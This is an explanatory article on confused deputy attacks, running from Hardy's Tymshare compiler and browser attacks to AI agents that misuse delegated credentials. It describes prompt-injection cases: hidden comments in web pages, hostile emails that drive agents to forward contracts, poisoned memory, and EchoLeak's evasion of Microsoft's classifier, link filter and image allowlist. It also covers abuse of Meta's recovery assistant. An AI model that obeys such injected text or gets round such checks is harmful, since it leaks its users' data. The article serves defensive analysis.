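# Confused deputy attacks and the abuse of delegated identity in AI agents

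## What is a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced by someone without that authority to use it on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break in, because the program is already allowed to perform the operation, but the operation serves the attacker's purpose. The term dates from 1988 in computer security. People first applied it to operating systems, later to web browsers, and now to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read mail, edit files and call other services with somebody's credentials.

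A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent and check. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, usually through a password or a cryptographic key, according to lecture slides from Princeton University. Authorization determines whether that principal may do what it asks. UCLA's *Access Control* reduces this to a yes-or-no question, whether the request fits the security policy. A confused deputy passes both checks, and harm follows even though both work as designed.

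### The compiler at Tymshare

Norm Hardy told the founding story in *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page paper from October 1988. It dates from about eleven years earlier, during his time around Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could give the name of a file where it would write debugging output. The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in SYSX. The compiler needed its own permission to do this, so the staff marked it with a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, its home directory.

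SYSX also held Tymshare's billing records, in a file named BILL. One customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Later writers tend to simplify Hardy's example. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report, Miller, Yee and Shapiro have the compiler write the billing records itself, so it needs access to BILL for its normal work. They acknowledge the change in a footnote and say that the point is the same, which is true of the attack. But their version leaves out that Hardy's compiler did not need access to BILL at all, and could write there only because its licence covered a whole directory when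 the job needed one file.

Narrowing the compiler's licence to STAT would have protected BILL but not STAT. A customer could still name STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would write over the statistics, using the same permission required to record them. Hardy warns in passing that any repair has to protect STAT as well, which rules out quite a few proposals.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

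Having the compiler check file names was not a good fix. Refusing every name in another directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing names in SYSX could have blocked people with proper access to that directory, and the programmers wrote the output code before the name SYSX existed. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and protecting those by name would have meant revising the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one.

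Hardy observes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff granted the licence, though nobody had changed the code. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then Hardy does not think the right change would have been clear. The operating system's rules for opening files were also becoming hard to get right. Each clause that let programs open files in new situations made holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs with legitimate needs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

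Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority: the permissions of the customer who runs it and the additional permissions its licence grants. It should use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it cannot tell the operating system which source a given request relies on. The system therefore opens a file if either source allows it.

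Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises just by naming an object, without saying which of its permissions it is using. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by magic for anyone they deem worthy. Hardy compares Tymshare's operating system to the Unix family, where file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request.

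Tymshare's engineers added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose between its licence and the customer's permissions before opening a file. Under the customer's permissions, a request to open BILL would fail, stopping the attack. This did not work as a general solution, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. Hardy reports that no generalisation was obvious and that the changes spread across the system.

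People who encounter the problem today often still look for a bug in the deputy program. Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, complained of this in a reply to Miller (2026) in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread about a chatbot's explanation of the term. Karp hears from colleagues that careless input handling causes the problem, or that the principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the permissions its task needs, cures it. He rejects both ideas and offers a definition that he says most people understand: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

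The STAT variant supports his strict view of least privilege. A narrower licence would have saved the billing records, but reducing permissions only limits what an attacker can ruin and doesn't remove the confusion. His definition fits Hardy's case exactly but is slightly too narrow for AI agents, where an attacker may supply a whole instruction and not only the name of a resource.

### Lists and capabilities

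Most systems use access control lists to decide who may do what. Each object has a list of principals and the operations each may perform on it. According to lecture slides from Pomona College, the system looks up the requesting principal and refuses the request if the principal is not on the list or lacks the privilege to perform the operation.

A capability works the other way round. It is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use, so a program that holds one needs no entry on any list. (AI researchers use the same word for what a model is able to do, which is a different matter altogether.)

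In a version of the Tymshare system that uses capabilities, the staff install the compiler with a capability for STAT, which it uses to write its statistics. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A customer who wants to destroy BILL would have to supply a capability for BILL, and does not have one. Typing the file's name does not work, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The original attack was possible because one mechanism specified which file to write and a separate one permitted the writing, whereas a capability both identifies the file and permits writing to it.

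Miller and colleagues consider a Unix file descriptor, which is a handle on a file that a program has already opened, nearly equivalent to a capability. Suppose the customer's command line opens the output file with the customer's permissions and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the customer names BILL as the output file, the command line fails to open it, so the compiler never receives anything to write to.

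It is tempting to think that lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same facts. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions in 1971 as a matrix with a row for each principal and a column for each object. For Tymshare it would look roughly like this:

| | Customer's output file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, while that customer runs it | write | write | write |

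Each column of an access matrix is an access control list, and each row is a list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues call the conclusion that the two are interchangeable the Equivalence Myth. They object mainly that the matrix leaves out how a program refers to an object. Programs in a system of access control lists need a separate naming scheme, such as file names, and these names carry no permission. A program can therefore use a name from one party with a permission from another, as happened with BILL. A capability is both the reference and the permission, so a program cannot receive one without the other. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority", and argue that no system of access control lists can have it.

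Given the compiler's licence, "write" is an accurate entry for it under BILL, but the table has no place to record for whom the compiler is writing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two models differ, but also that capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack.

Capabilities also require care from the programmer. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works risks becoming confused again, so it has to keep track of which capability it received for which purpose. They say that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Capabilities do let a programmer specify which authority to use for each operation, which the Tymshare compiler's programmers had no way to do.

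Some of this literature comes from people with a stake in capability systems. Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system is based on capabilities, and his paper ends by recommending it. He writes that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but gives no measurements in the paper. On a mailing list, Gutmann (2015) argues in *Do capabilities work?* that access lists better express what users want, for instance that only payroll and the employee concerned should see pay details. He thinks Unix and Windows settled on groups and permissions for practical reasons. A critic on the same list said the examples in *Capability Myths Demolished* were picked to suit capabilities.

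According to the Pomona College slides, access control lists make it easy to review who can reach an object and to withdraw access, but they are vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. Both points seem right. Lists work well in Gutmann's payroll example, where a person asks for a record and the system looks that person up, but the difficulty begins when a program stands between the person and the system.

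### More than two principals

Tyler Close, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, generalized this in *ACLs Don't* (2009). He argues that the access control list (ACL) model cannot make correct access decisions in interactions among more than two principals, because information needed for the decision is lost from one message to the next.

If a customer asks the operating system directly to open BILL, the system finds no entry for the customer and correctly refuses. If the customer instead gives the file name to the compiler, the compiler sends the operating system a request that carries the compiler's identity and the file name, but not the fact that the name came from the customer. The compiler's entry is accurate and the system looks it up correctly, but the decision is still wrong. It should have depended on who supplied the name, and that information was lost when the compiler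 made its request.

Close's abstract says that the published literature had long documented the flaw and that few people understood it. His web page for *ACLs don't* lists the paper as submitted to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and rejected. The argument seems sound for systems that decide by the identity of the immediate sender, as access lists normally do. It has less force against a system in which every request also includes reliable information about whom the sender is acting for, which is otherwise missing.

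One way to recover that fact is to inspect the call stack, the record of which pieces of code have called which. Close thought this was hopeless in browsers because they distinguish code only by its origin, meaning the site a page comes from (quoted in van Kesteren, 2009). If several small programs by different authors run in one page, they share an origin, so inspecting the call stack cannot tell them apart.

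An example from Close (2010) shows that the victim can lose secrets as well as files. A client program keeps its data with an outside storage service. To copy a file, the client reads from one web address and writes to another, and the service supplies both addresses. A dishonest service can supply, as the source, the address of a private resource that the client is allowed to read but the service is not. The client then fetches the contents and delivers them to the service, making only requests that it has permission to make.

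### The browser as deputy

The most familiar confused deputy is the web browser. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an undated essay on Close's site, compares the browser with Hardy's compiler. A browser acts for its user, with the user's logins, and also for every site whose pages it displays. The requests it sends don't show whether the user wanted them or a page caused them.

Cross-site request forgery exploits cookies, the small pieces of data by which a site recognises a logged-in user. The browser attaches a site's cookies to every request it sends to that site. For example, a user logged in to a mail service might visit a hostile page that makes the browser send the mail service a request to delete everything in the mailbox. Because the browser attaches the cookie, the mail service correctly authenticates the user, correctly finds that the user may delete the mail, and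 deletes it. Barth (2010) describes the attacker as disrupting the integrity of the user's session by injecting requests through the user's browser.

Clickjacking gets the user to supply a real click. The attacker builds a page with a game on it and covers the game with a transparent frame containing a page from another site where the user has an account. When the user clicks on the game, the click lands on an invisible button that sells shares or switches on the webcam. After researchers publicised the technique, many of the first proposals were to restrict transparent frames or similar display features. The Waterken essay argues that this misses the cause, and describes a version that doesn't need those features. The hostile page keeps the user clicking quickly, and just before one of the clicks it sends the browser to the page with the dangerous button.

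Sites usually defend against request forgery by putting an unguessable secret in each genuine form and rejecting any request without it. A hostile page cannot supply the secret, so its forged requests fail. The essay describes this as a step away from ambient authority, since the request must now carry its own proof of permission. It proposes the same defence against clickjacking, with the secret in the address of the page that holds the button. Close's *Web-key* turned the idea into a general convention for web addresses.

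Some people working on web standards preferred to build on cookies and origins, which the web was probably stuck with, and to reduce their risks. Close (2009) replied that the access control list model is inherently open to confused deputy attacks when more than two parties are involved, and compared abandoning it to giving up C for a language that rules out memory errors.

A secret in a web address is weaker than Hardy's capability, however, because it is a string of characters that anyone who can copy text can pass on. Miller and colleagues distinguish such strings from the capabilities in KeyKOS and most systems like it, where the operating system keeps capabilities separate from data so that a program cannot leak one by writing it into a file. The credentials that software now uses across the internet are mostly strings.

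### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a harness, the conventional software that runs the model. The model can read or change things outside itself only by writing a tool call, a structured request that the harness executes. Tools are the operations the harness offers, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. Many need credentials that belong to the user or to the organisation that operates the agent. The harness holds these credentials and uses them when it makes the call. It then returns the result as text, which the model takes in before writing its next request.

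The credential is often an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of granted access. A bearer token is an access token that works for whoever holds it. A scope is a label on the token that specifies which kinds of operation it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user or operator places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

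## How does an AI agent become a confused deputy?

An agent's harness holds credentials, and text determines how the harness uses them. The agent becomes a confused deputy when it acts on text from someone who could not have used those credentials directly. This person may be the agent's own user, if the agent has more rights than the user does. It may also be an outsider, such as the author of an email that the agent reads while acting with the user's rights. A defence against one of these attacks often does nothing to stop the other.

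### Users with fewer rights than the agent

Many agents act with permissions other than their user's. A developer who wants an agent to query a database has to give it an account with access, and the quickest choice is the developer's own account or that of the application the agent is part of. Everyone who uses the agent then works through that account. *ASI03*, a web guide to identity problems in agents, gives the example of Sarah, a customer service manager who may read customer records but not change them. She asks a question of an agent that runs on the credentials of Priya, a developer with full read and write access. The records system receives Priya's credentials, so it applies Priya's permissions to Sarah's question.

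Velida's *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* describes the same choice from the builder's side. His health-tracking project, Biotrackr, runs under a cloud account that can also reach a store of secrets, a registry of software images and the system's logs. He gave his chat agent a separate identity, with rights to a single database account, so that it couldn't reach any of these. This limits the damage a hijacked agent could do, but Sarah's problem would remain, because the agent has the same permissions whichever session a call comes from. Velida designed Biotrackr for a single user, so nobody there has fewer rights than the agent. If a company copied the design for a hundred employees, they would all share one set of permissions.

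Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give this situation an exact definition. They represent permissions as a relation R, which is a set of pairs. The pair (a, b) is in R if a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent acts on some target for a logged-in user, and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user is not allowed to access the target, but the agent is. In Siu and colleagues' example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the human resources (HR) database, so the pair (employee, HR database) is not in R. The pair (agent, HR database) is in R because the agent does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, both halves of the condition hold. They say the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions, in which case the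 database would have refused the query. The condition also describes Hardy's compiler, with the customer as the user and BILL as the target.

The paper classes the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", although its formula for that property requires only that the source of an instruction has logged in. The employee has logged in, but that doesn't establish whether they may see salaries, so a system that checked only this formula would miss the paper's own example.

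Quarkslab, a security company, built a medical chatbot to demonstrate the problem. A logged-in patient, John Doe, chats with a model that can call a tool to fetch the medical history for any patient number, and the tool doesn't check who is logged in. Quarkslab's testers, playing John, asked for another patient's history by number and got it. They then added a line to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when they submitted a web page about a diabetes study with a request for patient 2's history hidden in a comment, the chatbot returned the record.

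The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and a newer one might well have ignored the hidden comment. Quarkslab's fix works even if the model follows the comment. In the corrected tool, ordinary code checks that the patient number matches the logged-in user's before it fetches anything. A shorter version removes the number from the tool's inputs and always uses the one from the login session, so John can't specify another patient's record, whatever request the model writes.

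### Outsiders who write what the agent reads

Now suppose an agent holds exactly its user's rights. An employee's mail assistant can only read and send that employee's mail. A stranger sends the employee an email that causes the assistant to forward confidential contracts to the stranger. The stranger has used authority he does not have, but this is not a confused deputy attack under the definition above. The pair (user, mailbox) is in R, so the first half of the condition fails, as it would for anything the assistant did with the mailbox.

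Siu and colleagues treat this case as indirect prompt injection and give it a separate test. Under that test, an attack occurs when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In their example, an agent is summarising customer emails, and one email contains an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address. This meets both conditions because the sender has not logged in and sending the data does not help with the summary.

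A single condition can cover the stranger and the curious employee if "the party whose input determined the call" takes the place of "user":

(party whose input determined the call, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

Siu and colleagues do not give this restatement. In the salary case, the party is the employee, so the restatement reduces to the original condition. In the mail case, the party is the stranger, who has no right to the mailbox.

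The restatement covers more cases but is harder to apply, because someone has to work out whose input determined the call, and that may be unclear after an agent has read forty emails. Siu and colleagues' framework assumes a function that traces each action back to the inputs that served as instructions. They describe building this function as an open problem, and they concede that inputs can influence an action to different degrees, while their definition requires a yes or no.

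The wider condition also covers harmless cases. If someone tells a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the recipe's author determines the oven temperature without having any right to control the oven. This isn't an attack, because the user chose to give the author that much control. The condition therefore needs an exception for authority that the user has delegated, and it's hard to say how far that delegation extends. In another example from the paper, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe site specifies which of the user's payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation, because only the user should choose the card. But their combined rule for a secure action allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's task, and they say this purchase does. The combined rule therefore allows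 an instruction that they reject elsewhere in the paper.

Quarkslab's repair has a similar gap. Suppose the medical chatbot can also send messages, and John, meaning no harm, shows it a page written by somebody else. A hidden comment on the page contains instructions to retrieve John's history and send it to an address. The repaired tool checks John's number against his login, and they match, so it correctly returns his record. The chatbot's next tool call sends the record to the address in the comment.

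The two forms can also combine over time. Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that plants a note in an agent's long-term memory, stating that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases. When Alice later asks for data she has no right to see, the agent retrieves it. An outsider supplied the false permission, and a logged-in user received the data, perhaps without knowing anything was wrong.

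### From the inbox to the tool call

Suppose an employee's agent holds an access token with scopes for reading and sending mail. A stranger emails the employee an ordinary question about an invoice, then adds a paragraph asking any AI assistant that processes the message to send copies of recent contracts to an outside address.

The employee's mail server handles the message first. Mail servers usually check whether the sending machine may send for the domain in the "from" line, and screen for spam and malicious attachments. The stranger writes from his own address and attaches nothing, so the message reaches the inbox.

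The next morning, the employee asks the agent to summarise the new mail. The model writes a tool call to read the inbox, and the harness sends it to the mail service with the employee's token. The service checks that the token is valid, that its scope includes reading and that the mailbox belongs to the employee. The request passes all three checks, and the employee did ask for the mail.

The harness then puts the messages into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, call the part that does this the context composer. It joins the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and the outside content into one sequence. In their test system, it cut each field of a web page to 500 characters and otherwise left the text unchanged. They call the result "context flattening", because a stranger's text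 now appears beside the user's with little to show that the two differ in authority.

The model may next output the summary, or it may call a tool to search for contracts and then another to send them. This is the only stage where anything might weigh the stranger's paragraph against the employee's request. But the model has no list of permissions to consult. It generates a continuation of the text, so the outcome depends on its training and the text's wording.

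If the model writes a call to the "send" tool, the harness parses it and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, such as a well-formed recipient address. Unless the operator has set the harness to ask the user before sending, it attaches the employee's token and makes the call. The token is valid, belongs to the mailbox's owner and permits sending, so the mail service delivers the contracts. The employee receives a summary of the morning's mail.

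The employee may never notice. In experiments with web pages instead of email, Lan and colleagues found that an agent could send secrets to an attacker's server while its final answer looked harmless. They also studied agents that automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. The hostile text can then sit in the page's title or description, which the user neither asked for nor saw.

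Each check on the route reasonably tested the token, the format or the mailbox, but none tested where the recipient's address had come from. Close described the same loss of information in access control lists. The mail service has even less information for judging the request than Tymshare's operating system had, because the request carries the identity of a person who is allowed to send those contracts.

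### What has changed since the compiler

Hardy's compiler overwrote BILL every time a customer named it, but an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The harness samples each action from a probability distribution that the model computes from the user's request, the steps so far and whatever is in memory, so the same email can fail in one run and succeed in the next. Lan and colleagues' attack worked in most runs but not all, though only the sampling and the attacker's page changed. Ten refusals in ten attempts give a tester some evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, but they don't show that the agent will refuse the eleventh. The fault is also harder to locate than it was for Tymshare's programmers, who could point to the line of code that opened the file, because no one can identify a line in a language model that decides whether an email counts as an instruction.

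Authority is also spread across more parties in an agent than it was at Tymshare, where one program both made the request and held the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that different parties may choose the action, request the task, hold the credentials and receive the call. The model chooses and writes the call, the harness holds the token, and the service receives only the finished request.

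Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers, from top to bottom: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the services that carry out the calls. A user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use. An agent may therefore need the consent of several parties at once for a single call, which it could not get by switching between their authorities one at a time.

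The hostile request also reaches an agent by a different route. Tymshare's customer typed BILL into a file-name field, and the compiler's designers could know in advance that this field came from a customer. An agent has no such field. The stranger's instruction arrives in the same message and the same language as the invoice question the user wants summarised. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and where other people can leave instructions. Hardy's vandal also needed an account as a Tymshare customer, whereas anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email.

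### Is the email case really a confused deputy?

Some writers on agents doubt that the old term fits the second form. Lan and colleagues use it for their own attack, but they write that the ambiguity in the traditional problem is over which principal the deputy serves, while in theirs it "concerns what the principal intended". The agent works for the user throughout but wrongly treats text from a web page as part of what the user wanted.

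This argument has merit. A stranger who sends an email is not a principal in the mail system. He has no account there and no entry in its access lists, so the service has no permissions of his to apply instead of the user's. Running the agent with the user's rights solves the salary case but does not help here, because the agent already runs with those rights. Siu and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions, with one test for users who lack permission and another for outsiders who inject instructions.

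Surapani and colleagues, by contrast, call prompt injection a confused deputy variant in which untrusted content from a tool gains the authority of the human at the top of the chain. Cross-site request forgery is a precedent from the web. In that attack, the author of the hostile page has no account with the mail service, and the browser holds exactly the user's rights. If the term fits the browser, it probably also fits an agent that does the same thing after reading an email.

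The term does seem right for both forms, since it makes little difference to the owner of the contracts whether the person who borrowed the agent's authority had logged in. But Lan and colleagues have noticed something that the term can hide. The secret that a website puts in each web form to stop request forgery would not work in the mail agent. There, the employee's request and the stranger's paragraph enter the same context, and the same harness sends the tool calls that result from either. If the harness attached a secret to the employee's calls, it would attach it to the stranger's as well. Telling the calls apart requires judging what the employee meant by "summarise my mail", which no check in the browser ever had to do.

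The label also affects which fix people try. People who see the problem as a misunderstanding will try to train models that understand users better, while those who see it as misused authority will put a check outside the model, as Quarkslab did when it moved the fix from the instructions to the tool.

### Injection, theft and excess permissions

Prompt injection is one way to exploit a confused deputy, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Quarkslab's testers got their first stolen record by asking for it, with no injected text. When they later hid the request in a web page, the record still leaked because the tool was unchecked. Injection can also happen without a confused deputy. For example, text on a web page might make an agent praise a product in its summary, which is a nuisance but uses nobody's permissions.

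In token theft, the attacker obtains the credential and can use it from another machine, without the agent. A confused deputy keeps its credential and performs the operation for the attacker. Revoking a stolen token and issuing a new one locks out the thief, but if the token never left the harness, replacing it leaves the agent just as vulnerable to the next malicious email.

Excessive permissions are a separate problem, but they make either of these worse. Velida's agent had a separate identity with no access to the secrets store, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could not have used it to reach the secrets. The agent could still have misused the database it needed for its job. Similarly, a narrower licence at Tymshare would still have left STAT exposed.

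An agent can also misuse its permissions with no attacker present. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking agent that searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions when asked for recipes. The agent has permission to query that database, and no third party asked it to. They call this "capability misuse", using "capability" in its everyday sense, and distinguish it from the confused deputy because the agent's permissions don't exceed those of the user it serves.

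### OWASP's category

Many companies will encounter the problem as "Identity and Privilege Abuse", the third entry (ASI03) in the OWASP (2025) Top 10 for agentic applications. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published the list in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, written by a member of the list's review board, the entry covers attacks that exploit trust and delegation in agents to gain access and bypass controls. Attackers do this by manipulating delegation chains, inherited roles, control flow or the agent's context. Identity here includes the agent's defined persona as well as its keys, tokens and delegated user sessions.

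This entry lists the confused deputy as one of several examples, under the heading of trust between agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, summarises the entry in his slides as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. His example in *Agentic Security* (2026) is a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. When the assistant hands a task to a second agent with fewer privileges, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private project public or delete it. The attacker never holds the token, so the second agent is a confused deputy, though a leaked credential made the attack possible.

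The email case mostly falls under other entries in the list. Sotiropoulos illustrates the first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", with EchoLeak, an attack in which a hostile email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data. He also says in his slides that Copilot leaked the data with the victim's permissions, which makes it a confused deputy of the second form. The second entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers agents that stay within their authorised privileges but use a legitimate tool harmfully. An assistant that forwards its user's contracts to a stranger fits that description too.

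ASI03 also covers attacks that don't involve a confused deputy. OWASP (2025) summarized it at launch as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope, which could describe plain token theft. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a page from a company that sells protection against these attacks, puts confused deputies between agents "at the heart of" the category. But it also lists attackers who register a fake persona such as "Admin Helper" to inherit trust, which is impersonation. The category is useful for deciding what to fix, since OWASP recommends short-lived permissions for each task and a fresh authorization for each privileged action. A count of ASI03 incidents would be a poor measure of how common confused deputies are, because it would include some stolen tokens and leave out many hijacked mail assistants.

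### Three questions to ask of any agent

An organisation can find out whether an agent is exposed to confused deputy attacks by asking what authority the agent holds, who can write the content it reads, and whose permissions are checked when it acts.

The answer to the first question should come from the credentials, because a description of the agent's job can leave out much of what the agent is able to do. The answer should include rights that come with a shared application account, tokens left in memory from earlier tasks, and anything another agent has passed on. Sarah's agent was meant to answer questions about customers, but Priya's credentials could also change their records.

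The people who can write what an agent reads usually outnumber its users. For a mail assistant, they include everyone who can send the user a message. For an agent that browses or previews links, they include whoever controls a page's title and description. Tool results and stored memories can also carry text that an outsider wrote days before.

A valid token shows that the agent may act. To answer the last question, the organisation also needs to know who the agent is acting for in this particular call. The table applies all three questions to the agents above.

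| Agent | Authority it holds | Who can write what it reads | Whose permission is checked when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary assistant | The HR database | The employee asking | The agent's |
| Quarkslab's chatbot, original tool | Every patient's record | The patient, and authors of pages the patient submits | The application's |
| Quarkslab's chatbot, repaired tool | The logged-in patient's record | The patient, and authors of pages the patient submits | The logged-in patient's |
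| Mail assistant | The user's mailbox, with sending | Anyone who can email the user | The user's |

Where the last column names the agent or its application, any user with fewer rights can use the extra ones through the agent. Checking the user's permission prevents this. That check would be enough for the salary assistant, whose only input comes from the employee, but not for the mail assistant, because strangers can write what it reads and the user's permission covers everything they might ask for. Surapani and colleagues propose that the check use two records before each call, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the call came from. The mail service in the example receives a token, which gives it part of the first record and none of the second.

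## What has happened in real products?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. This was an example of the first form of the confused deputy, in which the person talking to the agent has fewer rights than the agent does. Most public cases of the second form, in which an outsider writes something the agent reads, are demonstrations by security researchers, who told the vendor about the flaw and published their work after it was fixed. There was no sign that criminals had already exploited these flaws.

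### Instagram's recovery assistant

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025 as a faster way for people locked out of their accounts to get back in, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The assistant's recovery tool, High Touch Support, could send password reset links for Instagram accounts. That authority belonged to Meta, and an ordinary user can't have the reset link for someone else's account sent to an address they choose.

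The attackers named an account and gave their own email address directly in the chat, without using hidden text or a planted document. A recovery tool can't require people to log in first, because it exists for people who can't log in. Siu and colleagues' definition starts from a logged-in user, so it doesn't quite fit this case. The wider condition does fit, because the attackers had no right to the account but their input determined the call made by a tool that did.

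According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check that the email address matched the one on file for the account. It should have rejected an unfamiliar address but sent the reset link there. Meta blames "a bug in a separate code path" and says the support tool itself worked as intended.

Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, instead describes hackers who repeatedly tricked a chatbot. If Meta is right, training the model to be more suspicious would have been the wrong fix, because ordinary code can compare two email addresses without any judgment. Quarkslab's repaired medical tool made the same sort of comparison. "Tricked" also overstates the effort involved, since the attackers mostly just asked. But "worked as intended" is too favorable a description of a support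 tool that took a stranger's address and passed it along.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the total number of victims was 20,225, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Meta describes this count as an upper bound, although Whittaker writes "at least" 20,225. It counts users who had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), whose passwords somebody reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of them may have been rightful owners recovering their own accounts.

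The count could also be too low, because it leaves out everyone with two-factor authentication. Meta says the attackers could log in only where two-factor authentication was off. Engadget reported claims by security researchers that it made no difference, and in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for reverse-engineering apps, says she lost a secondary account that had it turned on. These claims come from social media and Meta's letter contradicts them, so 20,225 remains the best figure available, though it could be too high or too low.

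The attacks began around 17 April and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). Telegram users had reportedly been discussing the flaw since March. The hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Short account names are valuable, and Krebs on Security (2026) relayed a boast that the stolen names would resell for more than half a million dollars.

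Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, which took the faulty code out of service, and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It required a security check on the affected accounts and promised to fix the email comparison before relaunching the tool. Android Authority also repeated claims that Meta had only removed a button and that takeovers were continuing. Nothing in Meta's letter supports those claims, but the letter is the company's own account of the fix.

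Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) had shown the same form of attack six months earlier, on a travel-booking agent that the company's researchers built with a database of invented customers. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that they got the agent to reveal other customers' records, including card details, and to cut the price of a trip to $0. The researchers had given the agent permission to read every record and change prices, and the person in the chat inherited both powers.

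### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's documents. It uses the employee's own access to search their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and puts relevant passages into the model's context. EchoLeak, the attack Sotiropoulos used to illustrate goal hijacking, is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

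Only employees can talk to Copilot, but it reads emails that anyone can send them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security wrote an email that Copilot would retrieve when the recipient asked about an ordinary business matter. The email led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data written into the image's web address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the researchers' server without the employee clicking on anything.

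Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had put several checks in the way. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, go through how each one failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the AI. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
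- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of the approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request.

The last of these was a second confused deputy. The browser trusted the service because it was Microsoft's, and that trust let the service relay a request on an outsider's behalf.

None of the checks tested whether text from outside the organisation should control what happened to data from inside it. Aim's researchers coined the term "LLM scope violation" for such control. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares the email to a low-privilege program that reaches protected files by running a more privileged Unix program. That is close to what Tymshare's customer did with the compiler, although Ravia doesn't use Hardy's term, "confused deputy".

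Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but they also write that private disclosure and repair prevented harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A severity score rates what an attacker could do with a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it.

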